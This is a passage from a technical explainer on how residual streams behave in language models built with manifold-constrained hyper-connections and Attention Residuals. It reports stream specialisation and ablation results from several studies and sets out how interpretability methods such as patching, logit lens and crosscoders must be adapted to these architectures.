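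Peng and colleagues also copied single streams between runs on prompts that differed by one word. Streams 0 and 2 had larger effects than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2's effect stayed strong well into the middle layers. They measured changes in the whole output distribution because the model passed their knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. The streams may therefore have different roles in a more capable model.

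### Do the streams specialise?

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, studied small language models with four streams and a less resource-intensive form of mHC. One stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote, and its vectors grew much longer than those of the other streams.

They suggest that starting the streams as identical copies contributes to this imbalance. Exchanging two streams and their weights leaves the model's output unchanged, so no stream has a distinct role at first, and a small early advantage can reinforce itself. When they multiplied each copy by slightly different learned numbers at the start, the imbalance shrank and the models usually predicted text better.

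Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found a different pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 43 layers and four streams. A typical attention or MLP part effectively used about two streams, but the dominant streams changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 were the most heavily read at 32 of the 44 parts in the first half, and streams 2 and 3 at 36 of the 42 in the second. After the first layer, the streams had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4, so they weren't copies of one another.

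The less-used streams still affected performance. Keeping only the three largest read or write weights for each token raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by at most 2.7%, but keeping only two raised it by 12–14%. Limiting the writes to two streams reduced accuracy on grade-school math problems from 95.8% to 58.2%.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the mixing matrices in the trained model:

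| Replacement | Layers | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 22–42 | 1.9% |
| No mixing | 0–21 | 41.4% |
| Each matrix's average over many tokens | 0–21 | 0.2% |

Mixing therefore matters only in the first half, and even there a fixed matrix works almost as well as one that varies by token. This makes the unrolled sum easier to use, because an analyst can treat most of the mixing as constant. Alimaskina and colleagues also found little mixing after the early layers. When they trained models with mixing only in every sixth layer, perplexity on held-out text barely changed (from 26.22 to 25.93 in one model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in a larger one). This is consistent with the 41.4% rise, because those models learned to work with little mixing, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost it after training.

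Streams can also be trained deliberately to specialise. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (November 2026), Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues trained text-search models in which half of the streams served matching by exact words and the other half matching by meaning. In the smaller of two model sizes, this raised the average search score above that of models in which both tasks used all the streams, from 0.431 to 0.449 with two streams and from 0.441 to 0.453 with four. The two groups of streams separated only in the final layers. The benefit remained when the researchers switched off mixing, so it came from the read and write weights.

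### Which methods carry over?

Attention and MLP parts still take in one vector per position and put out one vector per position. Methods that work on those inputs and outputs need no change, while methods that work on the accumulated stream need a new definition:

| Method | With mHC | With Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking attention between positions | No change | No change |
| Ablating or patching a layer's output | No change | No change |
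| Training a transcoder on an MLP layer | No change | No change |
| Direct logit attribution | Multiply each contribution by its weight in the final vector | Multiply each contribution by its weight in the final vector |
| Virtual weights | Multiply by the read, mixing and write weights | Multiply by the later layer's depth weight |
| Patching a position's whole state | Replace all the streams | Replace all the stored sources |
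| Logit lens | Choose how to combine the streams | Choose which depth weights to use |

Direct logit attribution is simplest in an mHC model that ends by averaging its streams, because the only extra factor is then the average write weight, $\bar w_k$. If the model combines its final streams unequally, the factor also depends on the mixing matrices. Like the normalisation scale, these factors are specific to one run and may change if a contribution is removed. An attribution graph would have to hold all the stream weights fixed, along with the attention patterns.

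Patching a whole position needs the most care with Attention Residuals. In an ordinary model, such as the one in Yan's addition study, replacing one vector replaces everything that earlier layers wrote at that position. With Attention Residuals, later layers can still read the embedding and the totals of earlier blocks, so replacing only one layer's input would leave the old information available to them.

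Sparse autoencoders need a decision about which stream to describe. Alimaskina and colleagues used a crosscoder, which computes one list of feature strengths $z$ for all the streams at a position but gives each feature a separate direction in each stream $s$:

$$\hat x^{(s)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}\, z$$

From layer 4 onwards, most features had their longest direction in the dominant stream. But a stream's number is meaningful only within its own model, because another training run could give the same role to a different stream.

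Carrying over attention knockout requires attention to be the only link between positions. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, built models with up to 28 billion parameters in which this isn't true. Before a layer attends over depth, each stored source becomes four streams. One is unchanged, and the other three add the same source's vectors from up to 3, 7 or 11 positions back, with learned weights. Information can therefore move between nearby positions without appearing in any attention pattern, so a routing account of such a model would also have to record this copying.
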